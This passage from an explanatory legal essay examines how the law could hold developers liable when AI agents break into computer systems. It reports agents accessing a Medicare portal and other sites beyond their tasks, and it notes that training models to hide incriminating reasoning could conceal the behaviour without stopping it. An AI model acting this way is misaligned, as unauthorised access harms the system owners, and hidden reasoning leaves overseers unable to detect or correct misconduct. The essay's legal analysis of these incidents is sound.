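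This approach would stop a company from escaping liability just by giving an employee's job to an agent. It would give no credit for the agent's good end, just as the law gave none for Morris's. But a company could be convicted of an intentional crime that no person there wanted. That is easier to accept when an employee commits the crime, because a company can tell its employees what the law is and expect them to understand it, and because the employee is guilty too.

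The evidence also poses a practical problem, because the developer usually controls both the model and the records of what it did. If incriminating reasoning could lead to a conviction, developers would have a motive to train models not to write it, and Google's accidental experiment suggests that this could remove the evidence without removing the behaviour. This approach would also leave the victim without a remedy if an agent got into the same files by mistake, even though the harm would be the same.

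### Recklessness

Recklessness requires less than intention. Under the Australian Code, a person is reckless about a result if they are aware of a substantial risk of it and taking that risk is unjustifiable in the circumstances they know about. A good end can therefore help justify a risk. For example, an ambulance driver with a dying patient may be justified in taking a risk on the road that would be reckless for a teenager showing off.

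OpenAI could argue that it has to test powerful models before anyone can know whether they are safe to release. That is a good reason to take some risks, but not risks it could avoid without spoiling the test. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that preventing such hacks could be as simple as "disconnecting the computer it is running on from the internet", but the Medicare agent needed the internet for its research and the Hugging Face agents found their own way online. A developer can still limit which sites an agent may contact, or review its actions within days instead of weeks, without stopping it from researching Australia's health spending.

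Even so, recklessness would not be enough for the access offence that Hattie mentioned, which requires intention and knowledge. It would not be enough for the access itself under the American law either, where recklessness matters only to the damage. Legislators would therefore need to create a new offence.

Recklessness also depends on what the defendant was aware of. OpenAI may not have been aware in June that its agents would break into government websites, but it has been since August. A company that never reviewed its old runs could keep pleading ignorance, so an offence of recklessness could make it legally safer not to review them. The Australian review recommended that the government explore protections for developers who report incidents and near misses. Such protections would reduce the legal risk of reviewing runs, but if they were too broad, they would also help companies that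 found problems and carried on.

### Negligence

A defendant can be negligent without being aware of any risk, by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

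Suppose a developer expects ten break-ins a year, each costing the victim $200,000, and could prevent half of them with better monitoring. The monitoring would save victims $1 million a year, so the developer would be negligent not to add it at a cost of $500,000. If the only effective precaution were to abandon a research programme worth $50 million to the public, the developer would not be negligent if it continued the programme. Courts don't usually calculate liability this way, but they consider the same factors. In New South Wales, legislation also requires them to consider the social usefulness of the activity that creates the risk.

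Negligence therefore gives more weight to a good end than the access offences do, but the end that counts is the developer's, not the agent's. Research on health spending might justify connecting an agent to the internet, but it would not justify leaving out a cheap safeguard. The agent's aim of finding useful figures would make no difference.

OpenAI could say that nobody foresaw a research task ending in a break-in. PM&C was unsympathetic, writing that such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". The excuse has weakened since, because by August Anthropic had also found its agents attacking outside organisations.

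If Services Australia sued for negligence, it would also have to show a loss of a kind the law compensates, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. As far as anyone knows, the agent harmed no patients and destroyed no data, so the main loss was probably the time staff spent investigating and making repairs. In the United States, victims of hacking can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it does not allow suits for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws if it could prove only carelessness.

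### Paying without being at fault

Under strict liability, nobody would have to prove that a developer was careless. Product liability rules, which make a dairy pay for contaminated milk, work this way, but they fit these incidents poorly. The Medicare agent was an internal model that OpenAI had not sold or supplied to anybody. The rules also mostly cover injuries and property damage. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for lost data only if the data was not for professional use.

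These rules would be more useful if a company sold an agent that then injured someone. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over the harm they cause. A claimant would still have to show that something was wrong with the system or with what the developer said about it. An incomplete objective might count as a design defect, in which case the maker of the planner that killed Herbert could be liable.

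A different kind of strict liability applies to activities instead of products. In much of the United States, someone who blasts rock with explosives has to pay for the damage even if they were careful. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI the same way. This would cover an agent that its developer never sold. But a court would first have to accept that AI research is abnormally dangerous, which is more plausible for some models than for others.

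Strict liability has an advantage when the end really is good, because it can make someone pay without saying they did anything wrong. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the ship battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently, since the ship might otherwise have been lost, but still made its owner pay the dock's owners $500 because the ship had been saved at their expense.

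OpenAI would be in a similar position if its testing were careful and worthwhile. It could continue, but it would have to compensate the people whose computers its agents entered. However, a company could treat such payments as the price of breaking into other people's systems, and the price of the Medicare break-in would have been low. Walsh has argued that it is almost impossible to fine companies like OpenAI enough. A payment of $10 million would be 0.001% of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

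### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so laws that depend on intention could give immunity to anyone who acts through a program. They propose a general approach of judging AI by objective standards instead, which means holding the people and companies behind it to those standards.

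The law could do this by presuming that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or by ignoring intention and either requiring reasonable care or imposing strict liability. Ayres and Balkin add that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. In copyright law, they would ask whether a company had taken enough steps to reduce the overall risk of infringement, rather than examining each output of its system. The same approach would suit a company with a billion runs, because a court could judge its precautions without deciding what it intended in the run that went wrong.

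Ayres and Balkin argue, in part, that requirements of intent exist to protect human freedom. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to win libel cases because people might otherwise be afraid to discuss them. A program can't be afraid, so it doesn't need this protection, but the person using it may. According to the Lowy Institute, an AI assistant hacked a gym's booking system earlier in 2026. If its user had only asked for a place in a class, convicting them of hacking would be absurd. The developer was in a much better position to prevent it, and under Ayres and Balkin's approach a court could take account of this by asking what precautions were reasonable for each of them.

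Presuming intention is also more acceptable in civil law than in criminal law. In 1960 Britain's highest court held that a driver who shook a policeman off his car could be guilty of murder if an ordinary person would have foreseen serious injury, even if the driver did not. Australia's High Court refused to follow that decision in 1963, and the British Parliament reversed it in 1967. Both objected to convicting someone of murder on the basis of what another person would have foreseen. A presumption about what an AI agent intended would be less objectionable if it led only to damages.

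Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the agent's goal would matter little. An agent that breaks into a portal to help a health researcher creates much the same risk as one that breaks in to win a game, so its developer would need to take similar precautions.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

The Australian review recommended that the government consider something similar in criminal law. A company would commit an offence if an AI model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said it should never be possible to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

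Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since 2024 a company has been liable if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The prosecution doesn't have to show that managers knew about the bribe, but it must show that the associate committed bribery, which has its own fault element. An AI agent could not satisfy that element. The proposed AI offence avoids this problem because it refers to harmful conduct instead of a crime.

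This would also separate the company's fault from the agent's. A jury would have to decide what a developer should have done, but not whether the agent intended to break in or knew that it was wrong. A good end would matter only as far as it affected which precautions were reasonable, so OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing out that its agent had been doing useful research.

The proposal might not cover the incident that led to it, depending on the meaning of "harmful". Albanese said that the direct effects of the Medicare incident were minor, and a court might decide that reading some file names and creating a test file harmed nobody. A law that covered the intrusion itself would include the incident, but it might also make a developer liable every time an agent opened a page that its owner had meant to keep private.

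The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. According to Bot Mutiny, the government is considering obligations that include independent testing and rapid reporting of incidents. A regulator could act on a missed deadline or a missing safeguard before anyone was harmed. When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not give a direct answer.
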